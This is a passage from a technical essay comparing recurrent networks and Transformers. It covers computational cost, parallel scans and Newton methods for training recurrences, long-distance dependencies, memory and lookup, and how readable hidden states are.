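Self-attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the length. It takes about a tenth as much computation as the recurrent layer on the 50-token sentence, but four times as much on the 2,048-token text. Self-attention takes less computation when n is smaller than d, which is 512 here. Vaswani and colleagues noted that this is usually the case for sentences in translation.

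These formulas show only how the work grows, and n²d leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Each of those matrices requires nd² multiplications, as does the output matrix that follows the heads. The scores and the weighted averages require n²d each, so a complete self-attention step requires 4nd² + 2n²d. An LSTM layer requires 8nd², because it multiplies the input by four matrices and the previous state by another four.

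| | n = 50 | n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention with all its matrices | 55 million | 6.4 billion |
| Feed-forward network of the same layer | 105 million | 4.3 billion |
| LSTM layer, one direction | 105 million | 4.3 billion |

By this count, self-attention does about half as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer at 50 tokens, rather than a tenth, and the length beyond which it does more moves to 1,024 tokens. With the feed-forward network included, a Transformer encoder layer does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer of the same width at every length. So if Transformers train faster than LSTMs of similar size, it must be because the hardware performs their arithmetic faster.

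### The 2017 results and what they cost

The large version of the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation after 3.5 days of training on one machine with eight P100 graphics processors. The best earlier result, which came from several models combined, was over two points lower. The base version scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on the same machine. GNMT, Google's recurrent translator with attention, had scored 24.6.

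Vaswani and colleagues also compared training costs in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications.

| Model | BLEU, English to German | Cost | BLEU, English to French | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

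For German, the large Transformer cost as much as GNMT and translated better, while the base model did better at a seventh of the cost. For French, the base model fell short of GNMT but cost about a fortieth as much. (The French score of 41.8 is the one in the abstract and the results table; the running text gives 41.0.)

Vaswani and colleagues estimated these operations rather than counting them. They multiplied the training time by the number of processors and by an estimate of how many operations each type of processor can sustain per second, which for the P100 was 9.5 trillion. For the base model, that is 43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^18 operations. This method treats a processor that is idle while it waits for the previous step as if it were calculating at full speed. The estimates are therefore a fair measure of how much hardware time each model used, adjusted for processor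 type, but they can't show that a recurrent model needs more arithmetic. They also reflect all the other differences between the systems, such as software quality and training settings.

### A recurrent translator with the Transformer's training techniques

Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tried to separate the effect of the Transformer's architecture from the effects of the techniques that came with it. Two of them, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had also worked on the Transformer. They started from GNMT and added several attention heads between decoder and encoder, layer normalization, and label smoothing, which trains a model to put slightly less than full probability on the reference word. They replaced the encoder's one bidirectional and seven ordinary layers with six bidirectional ones. They also trained all copies of the model in step and raised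 the learning rate gradually at the start. They called the result RNMT+ and trained it and the Transformer on the same data in the same software framework.

| Model | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Sentence pairs per second per processor | Processor-hours, German | Processor-hours, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – | – |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 39.43 | 160 | 272 | 1,440 |
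| Transformer, large | 27.94 | 40.73 | 50 | 768 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 30 | 1,280 | 3,840 |

(Processor-hours are the training time multiplied by the number of processors, 16 for the Transformers and 32 for RNMT+.)

On German, GNMT was 3.3 points behind the large Transformer, but RNMT+ was half a point ahead. The Transformer's score of 27.94 is below the 28.4 reported in 2017 mainly because Chen and colleagues scored more strictly. They did not average several saved versions of the model or tidy up the output, and tidying alone was worth about 0.6 points. Their large Transformer was also bigger than the original, with 375 million parameters against 213 million. They may have put more effort into tuning RNMT+, which was their own proposal, so its half-point lead means little. But RNMT+ at least matched the Transformer, which is enough to show that recurrence had not been holding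 back translation quality.

Removing the techniques one at a time hurt both models. On French, RNMT+ lost 0.7 points without label smoothing, 0.6 without multiple heads and 1.3 without synchronized training. The large Transformer lost 0.2 points without label smoothing and 0.9 without multiple heads, and it became unstable without synchronized training. Neither model trained stably without layer normalization. A mixed model with the Transformer's encoder and the recurrent decoder scored 41.12, while one with the recurrent encoder and the Transformer's decoder scored 39.92. At least on this task, self-attention seems to have been more useful for reading the source than for writing the translation.

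RNMT+ was still slower to train, but by much less than tenfold. It finished in about the same number of days as the large Transformer because Chen and colleagues gave it twice as many processors. It used 1.7 times as many processor-hours as the large Transformer on German and twice as many on French. The amount of arithmetic can't explain this, because one forward pass on a pair of 50-token sentences takes 28.1 billion operations in RNMT+ and 31.2 billion in the large Transformer. Multiplying these counts by the sentence pairs each processor handled per second shows that a processor running the large Transformer did about 1.85 times as many operations per second as one running RNMT+. This is good evidence for the premise about hardware. With short sentences and large batches, the serial chain slowed training by roughly a factor of two. The base Transformer scored 1.2 points below RNMT+ on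 German, with about a fifth of the processor-hours.

### Linear recurrences in parallel

The remaining premise is that a chain of n states takes n steps to compute. For one large class of recurrences it is false. A linear recurrence has the form

h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t

where a_t and b_t may depend on the token at position t but not on the previous state. Substituting the first step into the second gives

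h_2 = a_2 (a_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

This has the same form as a single step. Two steps with the pairs (a_1, b_1) and (a_2, b_2) are equivalent to one step with the pair

(a_2 a_1, a_2 b_1 + b_2)

The rule for combining steps does not involve any state, so one processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, even before the state h_2 is known. The steps have to stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way.

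Take four steps that start from h_0 = 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (a_t, b_t) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0.2, 3) | (0.5, 1) |
| State, computed in order | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

In the first round, steps 1 and 2 combine into (0.25, 2), and steps 3 and 4 into (0.1, 2.5). In the second round, these two pairs combine into (0.025, 2.7), which covers all four steps, while another processor combines (0.25, 2) with step 3 into (0.05, 3.4). Applying the pairs that start at step 1 to h_0 = 4 gives h_2 = 0.25 × 4 + 2 = 3, h_3 = 0.05 × 4 + 3.4 = 3.6, and h_4 = 0.025 × 4 + 2.7 = 2.8.

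This procedure is called a parallel scan. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the number of rounds as the base-2 logarithm of the length, rounded up, so 1,024 tokens take 10 rounds and 65,536 take 16. Self-attention takes fewer, a constant number, but only if a weighted average over n tokens counts as a single operation. Adding n numbers in pairs also takes about log₂ n rounds, so the two designs hardly differ when those additions are counted.

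The idea predates the Transformer. Gonzalez's Stanford dissertation, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), traces it to a 1973 method that Stone developed with the ILLIAC IV in mind, an early parallel computer designed for 256 processors. Martin and Cundy applied the idea to recurrent networks three months after the Transformer paper.

The scan does have a cost. If the state is a vector, a_t becomes a matrix, as in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), and the same rule holds. But to combine two steps, a program now has to multiply two matrices, which for d = 512 takes 134 million multiplications, whereas an ordinary step multiplies a matrix by a vector and takes 262,144. Martin and Cundy avoided this by using diagonal matrices, so that each number in the state has its own multiplier and does not affect the others within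 the layer. Even then, they estimated that the scan does about three times the work of the serial loop. They measured its speed relative to that loop on a graphics processor, first alone and then inside a two-layer network of simple recurrent units, an existing linear design:

| Sequence length | Scan alone, three state sizes | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 to 0.06 times | 0.28 times |
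| 256 | 0.22 to 0.86 times | 0.84 times |
| 4,096 | 1.0 to 3.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 65,536 | 17.5 to 41.8 times | 9.2 times |

On sentences of ordinary length, the scan would have slowed a translator down, but linear networks have another advantage there that doesn't depend on it. In an LSTM, the gates depend on the previous state, so a program has to multiply that state by several matrices at every step. In many linear designs, the gates depend only on the input tokens, so a program can do the matrix multiplications for all positions at once before the loop starts. The loop then contains only operations on single numbers, which take little compute. Martin and Cundy mention that the designers of two such networks claimed they ran about ten times faster than an optimized LSTM, even with the loop run serially.

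They also built a variant of the LSTM whose gates read a linear summary of the earlier tokens instead of the previous state. The test was to read a sequence of random vectors and report the sign of the first one. On sequences of 1,024 and 8,192 steps, the variant learned this 6 to 10 times faster than an optimized LSTM. At about a million steps, it learned the task in under ten hours on one graphics processor, while the LSTM had not learned it after several days. The task requires little besides long memory, so it doesn't show how well the variant would model language.

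### Nonlinear recurrences and Newton's method

Ordinary LSTMs and the gated units of Cho and colleagues are nonlinear, so their steps don't combine this way. For example, if h_t = h_{t-1}² + b_t, two steps together contain the fourth power of h_0, and ten steps contain its 1,024th power. The combined step keeps getting more complicated, so combining steps in advance saves nothing. Gonzalez cites 1975 work by Hyafil and Kung, and by Kung alone, showing that recurrences of this kind, unlike linear ones, generally gain little from parallel processors.

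There is a way around this that uses repeated approximation. In 2023, two groups independently combined the scan with Newton's method, a standard procedure for solving nonlinear equations. The program first guesses all the states at once. It then replaces the function f at each position with a straight line that touches it at the current guess:

new h_t = f(old h_{t-1}) + J_t × (new h_{t-1} − old h_{t-1})

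J_t is the slope of f at the old guess. Everything marked "old" is known, so this is a linear recurrence in the new states, which a scan can solve. The program then repeats this with the new states as the next guess.

Suppose the recurrence is h_t = 0.25 h_{t-1}² + 1, with h_0 = 0 and a first guess of 1 everywhere:

| | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | h_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
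| After one iteration | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3750 | 1.4375 |
| After two iterations | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4834 |
| Computed in order | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4835 |

After two iterations, only the last state is still slightly off, and a third makes it exact. Gonzalez proves that, starting from the beginning of the sequence, each iteration makes at least one more state exact, so n iterations are always enough for n states. Running all n would be slower than the ordinary loop, so the method is faster only if it gets close to the answer in a handful of iterations.

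Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, used this method at Apple to train gated recurrent networks as language models. Three iterations were enough for both of their designs, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, before and after training. The backward pass is easier, because the gradient at one state is always a linear function of the gradient at the next, so a single scan computes it. They report speed-ups of up to 665 times over applying the same network naively one token at a time. An optimized serial program would narrow that margin, so the more useful comparison is with other language models:

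| Model | Perplexity, 400 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 7 billion | Time per training step, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 | 520 ms |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 | 613 ms |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 | 715 ms |
| Mamba2 (linear recurrence) | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 | – |

The nonlinear networks had higher perplexity than the Transformer at the two smaller sizes and lower perplexity at the two larger ones. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 18 percent longer for ParaGRU than for the Transformer. The order varied on multiple-choice tests. ParaGRU chose the right ending for a short description 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Transformer, while ParaLSTM scored slightly below the Transformer. The recurrent models had a short convolution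 and an extra gate that the Transformer lacked, so their lower perplexity can't be credited to recurrence alone. Danieli and colleagues claim only that classical recurrent networks can train efficiently at this size and compete with current designs.

These networks differ slightly from the classical ones, because a full Newton step needs a d × d matrix of slopes at every position, which for d = 512 and 2,048 tokens is 537 million numbers per layer. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by making the networks' own state matrices diagonal or nearly so, as Martin and Cundy had done, and relied on the feed-forward networks to mix the numbers in the state. Gonzalez keeps the original network and uses only the diagonal of the slope matrix in the calculation. The states still converge to the exact answer, but they need more iterations, each of which takes less computation. With an untrained gated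 network, both this method and the full Newton method were up to twenty times faster than computing the states in order.

The number of iterations the method needs depends on whether small differences in the network's state grow or shrink over time. If two copies of a network start from slightly different states and read the same text, the difference between them after t steps is roughly e^(λt) times the initial one, where λ is called the largest Lyapunov exponent. At λ = −0.1, a difference shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size in 100 steps, and at λ = 0.1 it grows 22,000-fold. Gonzalez shows that when λ is negative, the number of Newton iterations grows only with the logarithm of the length. Each iteration is a scan, so the total time grows with the square of the logarithm. When λ is positive, the method converges too slowly to be worth using.

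The reason is how errors spread. In a stable network, a wrong guess near the beginning hardly affects later states, so the program can correct distant parts of the sequence at the same time. But in an unstable network, any remaining error near the beginning ruins all the later states, so the program has to correct them almost one by one. Danieli and colleagues limited the size of certain parameters during training to keep the states from overflowing, which also limits the slopes and probably helps the iterations converge. Stability is in tension with memory, because a network that has to retain a word for thousands of steps needs some differences between states to last that long, which pushes λ toward zero.

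The claim that recurrence precludes parallel training was mathematically too broad even in 2017, because linear recurrences were a known exception. Nonlinear networks with stable dynamics became another once Newton's method was combined with the scan. The claim may still hold for unstable nonlinear recurrences, where parallel Newton methods offer no useful speed-up, although another method might. It was sound as a practical judgment about the LSTM translators of the time, because their designers had no working method for computing the states of one sentence in parallel, and the processors they trained on were built for parallel work.

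## The second reason: connecting distant words

Vaswani and colleagues also argued that self-attention makes it easier to learn connections between distant words, because a signal passes through fewer operations between them. The usual summary, that Transformers "capture long-range dependencies" better, conflates three properties of a network. Path length is the number of operations between two positions. Memory size is how many numbers the network can keep about the text so far. Lookup is the ability to find a particular earlier item once a later word makes it relevant.

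A network can have short paths between distant words, the ability to search for a word by its content, or a large memory without having the other two. A convolution can connect distant words through a few layers, but it weights words by their position in the window, regardless of what they are, so it can't search for a particular word. A recurrent network with a huge state would have a large memory, but the paths between distant words would still be long.

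### Path length and the vanishing gradient

The 2017 comparison gives the path length for each type of layer. A path length of O(n) grows in proportion to the distance n, one of O(log n) grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, and one of O(1) stays constant.

| Layer | Path length | Words 50 apart | Words 2,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | O(n) | 50 | 2,000 |
| Dilated convolution with windows of 3, as in ByteNet | O(log n) | 4 | 7 |
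| Self-attention | O(1) | 1 | 1 |

A long path matters in training because backpropagation has to carry the gradient back along it. If the loss L depends on the last state h_n, its gradient with respect to the first state is a product:

∂L/∂h_1 = ∂L/∂h_n × J_n × J_{n-1} × … × J_2

Here J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t-1} is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in h_t changes with each number in h_{t-1}. If the state is a single number and every J_t is 0.9, then 50 steps multiply the gradient by 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so a word 50 positions back has almost no influence on how training changes the parameters. This problem is called the vanishing gradient. The gradient can also explode: if every J_t is 1.1, the same 50 steps multiply it by about 117.

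The factors tend to resemble one another because a recurrent network uses the same parameters at every step. Garg, Dhillon and Yu (2019), in *Multiresolution Transformer Networks*, point out that a Transformer's layers don't share parameters, which makes it less prone to both problems. Its residual connections also give the gradient many short routes through the layers. Garg and colleagues consider these features as important to the Transformer's success as the short distance between positions.

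An LSTM deals with the problem through its memory cell:

c_t = f_t × c_{t-1} + i_t × g_t

Here f_t and i_t are the gates for old and new content, and g_t is the new content. If we ignore the indirect effect of old content on the gates, each step along the cell multiplies the gradient by f_t. The path is as long as before, but the gradient no longer has to shrink along it. After 50 steps, all of the gradient remains if f_t is 1, and 61 percent remains if f_t is 0.99. After 2,000 steps at 0.99, only about two billionths of it remains.

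The signal can also be weak over a one-step path. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, so the gradient that reaches a value through that average is multiplied by the value's attention weight. If the head spreads its weight evenly, the gradient is multiplied by 0.02 for 50 words and by 0.0005 for 2,000. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, that averaging reduces resolution, and used several heads to counteract it. Still, this 1/n factor shrinks far more slowly than 0.9^n, and a head can learn to put more weight on the right word.

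For translation, the change in 2017 was also smaller than the table suggests. Recurrent translation models had used attention between the two sentences since 2014, so each source word was already one step away from each word of the translation. Long paths remained only within each sentence, for example between a subject and its verb.

### Testing agreement over long distances

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, noted that the path-length argument was purely theoretical and tested it on subject-verb agreement. They trained recurrent, convolutional and self-attention translation models on about 5.9 million English-German sentence pairs. They gave each model an English sentence with two German translations that differed only in whether the verb was singular or plural, such as "Plan … wird" (singular, correct) and "Plan … werden" (plural, wrong). A model passed if it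 gave the correct translation the higher probability.

The original recurrent and convolutional models lacked several of the Transformer's other components, such as multiple heads and feed-forward layers. After publication, Tang and colleagues trained a second set of models, making the three designs as similar as possible. The accuracies below are for sentences with more than ten words between subject and verb.

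| Model | BLEU, original | Agreement, original | BLEU, matched | Agreement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 23.3 | 95.1% | 25.6 | 96.9% |
| Recurrent, stronger design | 24.7 | 96.3% | – | – |
| Convolutional | 23.9 | 84.9% | 25.4 | 85.0% |
| Transformer | 26.7 | 97.1% | 26.1 | 96.6% |

In the original set, the Transformer had the highest accuracy overall, but it beat the stronger recurrent model only at distances of 11 and 12 words. From 13 words on, the recurrent model did equally well or better, even though a short path should help most at those distances. In the matched set, the ordinary recurrent model and the Transformer performed almost equally well.

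The convolutional model is a clearer counterexample, because it has shorter paths than the recurrent models but did far worse. This was partly because its layers covered only 16 words. Widening the windows from three words to seven raised its accuracy to 91.3 percent, still below the recurrent models, while its BLEU score fell from 23.9 to 23.3. Even when the subject and verb were within the span its layers covered, the convolutional model made more errors than the recurrent one. A short path evidently isn't enough to learn agreement, and gated recurrent models learn it without much difficulty at these distances despite their longer paths.

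Tang and colleagues suspected that self-attention was instead better at working out which meaning a word has in context. For example, the German word "Schlange" can mean a snake or a line of people. The team tested 7,200 such cases from German to English, each with one correct translation and an average of 3.5 wrong ones, and 6,700 from German to French.

| Model | English, original | English, matched | French, original | French, matched |
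|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 84.0% | 88.1% | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Convolutional | 82.3% | 87.2% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Transformer | 90.3% | 89.1% | 76.7% | 76.8% |

In the original results, the Transformer led the recurrent model by 6.3 points in English and 4.5 in French. In the matched set, the lead was about one point in each language. Most of the original lead therefore seems to have come from components that a recurrent translator can also have, much as Chen and colleagues found for BLEU with RNMT+.

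### The dispute over hierarchical structure

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, found evidence favoring recurrence. They trained LSTMs and Transformers as language models on English sentences and checked whether, after a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is". Here "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. The LSTM was consistently more accurate, and its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. It was also more accurate when they trained both designs directly to predict whether the verb was singular or plural.

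Their other task used an artificial language with six words and the operators "and", "or" and "not". The model had to classify the logical relation between two expressions, such as whether one entails the other. The two designs did equally well when trained on expressions with up to 12 operators. When the training expressions had at most six, the LSTM did better both on expressions of that length and on longer ones. Tran and colleagues suggest that an LSTM learns the structure of its input better because it has to compress everything it has read into one vector.

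Tang and colleagues blamed the settings, in particular the small number of attention heads. They trained small translation models with similar settings on about 135,000 sentence pairs. On long-distance agreement, the recurrent model scored 77.7 percent, compared with 71.9 for a Transformer with two heads, 73.8 with four and 75.3 with eight. Going from two heads to eight closed over half the gap.

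Tang and colleagues also trained their original, larger models on the same small amount of data. The recurrent model scored 77.3 percent and the Transformer 74.6, whereas with 5.9 million pairs the Transformer had been two points ahead. The recurrent model was ahead in every run on small data, which suggests that recurrence may help when examples are scarce, although they described the small-data results as similar. This may be because a recurrent network has word order built in, while a Transformer has to learn to use its position vectors.

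Others turned to strings of nested brackets, which isolate hierarchical structure from the rest of language. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved that two layers of self-attention can generate such strings correctly if the depth of nesting has a fixed limit. The first layer computes the depth at each position by counting each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, then averaging the values so far. For "( [ ]", the averages are 1, 1 and 1/3, which correspond to depths of 1, 2 and 1. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. After "( [ ]", that bracket is "(", so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

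Trained networks gave mixed results. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained LSTMs and Transformers on strings of up to 50 brackets nested at most ten deep. With two types of bracket, both scored 99.9 percent on strings of that length. On strings of 102 to 150 brackets, the LSTM scored 96.0 percent and the Transformer 36.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the Transformer failed because it had never trained on the vectors for those later positions.

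The experiments of Yao and colleagues support this explanation. Their Transformers also failed on longer strings when position was represented with sines and cosines or with learned vectors. But when each position was a single number that grew steadily along the string, Transformers trained on up to 700 brackets stayed almost perfect up to 1,400. These Transformers also needed fewer numbers per token than the LSTM to pass 95 percent accuracy, 30 per layer compared with 50. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how the model represents position, and recurrence doesn't appear necessary for handling nested structure.

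In response to Tran and colleagues, Garg and colleagues tested a Transformer on a practical task, suggesting a user's next search query from the earlier ones in the same session. Their model had one level for the words of a query and another for the sequence of queries. On search logs from AOL, it scored at least 20 percent higher than the best recurrent model on every precision measure. Search queries are short, so long paths are unlikely to explain the recurrent models' lower scores.

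### Translation with fixed attention patterns

If the Transformer's encoder works well because it learns connections between distant words, removing those connections should make translation worse. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, replaced seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer with patterns that depend only on position. Three put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over more tokens, with more weight toward one end. For the sixth token, for example, the head for earlier context gives the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The decoder kept all its learned attention, including its attention to the source sentence.

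| Encoder heads in each layer | BLEU, English to German | German to English | Vietnamese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 26.15 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 29.16 |
| Eight fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 28.97 |
| One learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 25.03 |

The German scores fell by less than half a point when the encoder had no learned attention. The Vietnamese score rose by almost three points, probably because the model had only 133,000 sentence pairs to learn attention patterns from. The model with seven fixed heads did as well as the original on subject-verb agreement, however far apart the subject and verb were.

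Raganato and colleagues then switched off individual heads in the trained German models. Without the fixed head for the previous token, the models lost about three points, and without the learned head they lost less than one. The learned head mattered more for word meanings, where accuracy fell from 83.4 to 81.6 percent without it. It also mattered more when the decoder had only one layer. Switching it off then lowered scores by 2.2 points for translation into German and 4.1 for translation into English. A deep decoder can apparently make up for an encoder that doesn't select words by their content.

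These encoders still have short paths between distant words, since some of the fixed patterns reach across the whole sentence. They can't look up a word by its content, though this seems to matter little for translating single sentences. Chen and colleagues had found self-attention more useful in the encoder than in the decoder, but little of that benefit can have come from learning which distant words to attend to.

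### How much each design can store

Language models read much longer texts than sentence translators do, and LSTMs do fall behind on these. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. They compared the loss at different positions in the text for models with the same number of parameters. LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as Transformers did, but were worse on later ones. The models perform equally when there is little earlier text, so the difference lies in how they use it. Longer paths, a smaller memory or poorer lookup would each produce this pattern.

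An LSTM with six layers of width 512 stores a hidden state and a memory cell in each layer, a total of 6 × 512 × 2 = 6,144 numbers, however long the text is. The original Transformer has the same depth and width, but its key-value cache grows by 6,144 numbers with every token, so it holds 614,400 after 100 tokens.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that any model that updates a fixed-size state token by token will fail to copy most random strings once they are long enough. The model has to read the whole string before writing it out. If two different strings leave it in the same state, it gives the same output for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A 10-bit state can take 1,024 values, but there are about a million 20-bit strings, so a model with that state can copy at most one in a thousand of them correctly. To copy longer strings reliably,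 the state has to grow in proportion to their length.

At ordinary text lengths, the theorem is weak support for the Transformer. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. If each of the LSTM's 6,144 numbers has 32 bits, the state has room for about 12,600 tokens. A trained network probably can't use all those bits, because nearby values of a number tend to have nearly the same effect. Even so, the theorem alone can't explain failures on texts of a few hundred tokens.

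### Finding an earlier item

Jelassi and colleagues also showed how a two-layer Transformer can copy a string. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run of tokens in the original, and writes the token that comes next there. If it is copying "translator" letter by letter and has written "trans", it looks for "ans" and finds that "l" follows. This can go wrong only if the same run occurs twice in the original. With runs of five letters, the chance of such a repeat in a random string of 300 letters is under 0.8 percent. The model needs only slightly longer runs for much longer strings, so its number of parameters grows with the logarithm of the length. (Its cache still grows in proportion to the length.)

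Trained Transformers seem to use a similar method. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences of letters into the strings, accuracy stayed roughly the same for sequences of up to four letters and dropped for longer ones.

They compared Transformers with an LSTM and with Mamba, a language model that uses a linear recurrence. The Transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM had 40 million, the most they managed to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM didn't learn to copy at all. A string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 32-bit numbers, so these recurrent models were far from the limit in the theorem.

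The models also differed on strings longer than those in training. All of them eventually learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters, the maximum length in training. Beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost at once, while that of the Transformers declined gradually. One Transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Some of its heads could attend only to the last few tokens, and others could attend to the whole text but had no position information.

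A variant of the task separates lookup from distance. The model receives a text and a short key that occurs somewhere in it, and has to output the tokens that follow the key. When the text comes first, the model has to keep all of it, because which part it needs depends on the key. When the key comes first, the model can compare it with the text as it reads, keep the few tokens that follow the match, and ignore the rest. In both cases, the model may have to carry the answer across many tokens from the match to the output.

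Jelassi and colleagues trained the models on up to 30 tokens and tested them on longer inputs. With the key at the end, the Transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens, while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length. With the key at the start, Mamba and the LSTM had perfect accuracy at the longer lengths and beat two of the Transformers. The recurrent networks could retain a short answer across many tokens, but did poorly when they had to retain the whole text before learning which part they needed.

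The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same collection of text. They gave each model a phone book of invented entries and asked for one person's number. With about 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was more accurate than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The two largest models answered questions about short paragraphs equally well, but Mamba's accuracy fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

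Memory size plays some part in this. Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts the models had to copy, which makes the texts harder to compress. Both kinds of model did worse, but Mamba's performance fell more, and even the largest Mamba model copied no shuffled 300-token text correctly. If Mamba's only problem had been finding the right place in what it had stored, shuffling should not have lowered its performance so much more than the Transformers'. A recurrent model apparently runs short of usable memory well before its state reaches its theoretical capacity.

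*Zoology* (2023) estimated how much lookup matters for predicting ordinary text, which rarely contains phone books. It compared 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions. The best convolutional designs trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, and 82 percent of the gap was due to associative recall, the ability to repeat a pairing from earlier in the text. For example, if a story mentions "Captain Okoro" and later has "Captain" again, a model with good recall gives "Okoro" a high probability. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

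These models weren't LSTMs, so the 82 percent doesn't directly apply to the 2017 choice. But convolutions have shorter paths than recurrent networks and were still poor at recall, which counts against path length as the explanation. *Zoology* also reports that adding a limited form of attention, in which the input determines which positions the model connects, closed 97.4 percent of the gap.

A model can have low average perplexity and still have this weakness. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size, yet they were much worse at the phone book task. In 2025, Danieli and colleagues reported recurrent networks with lower perplexity than a Transformer at 7 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that these networks can find an earlier item as reliably. Pythia and Mamba both date from 2023, and later recurrent designs may do better at lookup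 than Mamba did.

Recurrent networks have an advantage over Transformers when a task needs only a small, constantly updated memory. Jelassi and colleagues cite *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), in which LSTMs easily tracked a simple value through unfamiliar sequences but Transformers failed to.

Lookup best explains the Transformer's advantage on long texts, of the three properties. It depends on memory, because a model can only look up what it has stored, and the cache stores an entry for every token. Path length explains the least, at least when the recurrent network has gates. This would also account for the different results in translation and language modeling. A recurrent translator could already look up any source word through attention, so replacing its recurrence with self-attention added little over long distances. An ordinary LSTM language model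 has no attention, so switching to a Transformer made lookup possible.

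## What a hidden state shows an analyst

A recurrent network's fixed-size state makes it hard for the network to copy long strings, but makes the network easier to study. In h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}), earlier tokens affect h_t only through h_{t-1}. If two texts leave the network in exactly the same state, it gives the same probabilities for any continuation. The state therefore contains everything about the earlier text that can affect later output. In an LSTM, the full state consists of the hidden state and the memory cell of every layer.

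A complete summary can still be hard to read, because the network may spread a piece of information over hundreds of numbers. But the analyst knows that the information is somewhere in the state. If a language model reliably continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", its state after "cabinet" must contain something that distinguishes a plural subject from a singular one.

### How attention bypasses the state

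In the translator of Sutskever and colleagues, the source sentence could influence the decoder only through its state. The decoder that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2014 has a second source of information:

s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_i)

Here y_{i-1} is the previous word of the translation and c_i is the context vector. Suppose two source sentences lead the decoder to the same state after the same word. Their annotations still differ, so the decoder can compute different context vectors and write different next words. A complete summary now has to include all the annotations, which contain 80,000 numbers for a 40-word sentence, compared with 1,000 in the decoder's state.

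The encoder's two networks are still plain recurrent networks, so each one's state is a complete summary of the words it has read. A decoder-only Transformer has no single vector that holds such a summary. Its key-value cache is complete, but it grows with every token and divides the information among positions, layers and heads.

### Reading single cells

The simplest way to read a state is to look at one number at a time. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They printed passages with each character colored by the value of one memory cell. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the line break, acting as a counter of line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments. The quotation cell stayed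 on for about 230 characters, even though backpropagation stopped after 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones.

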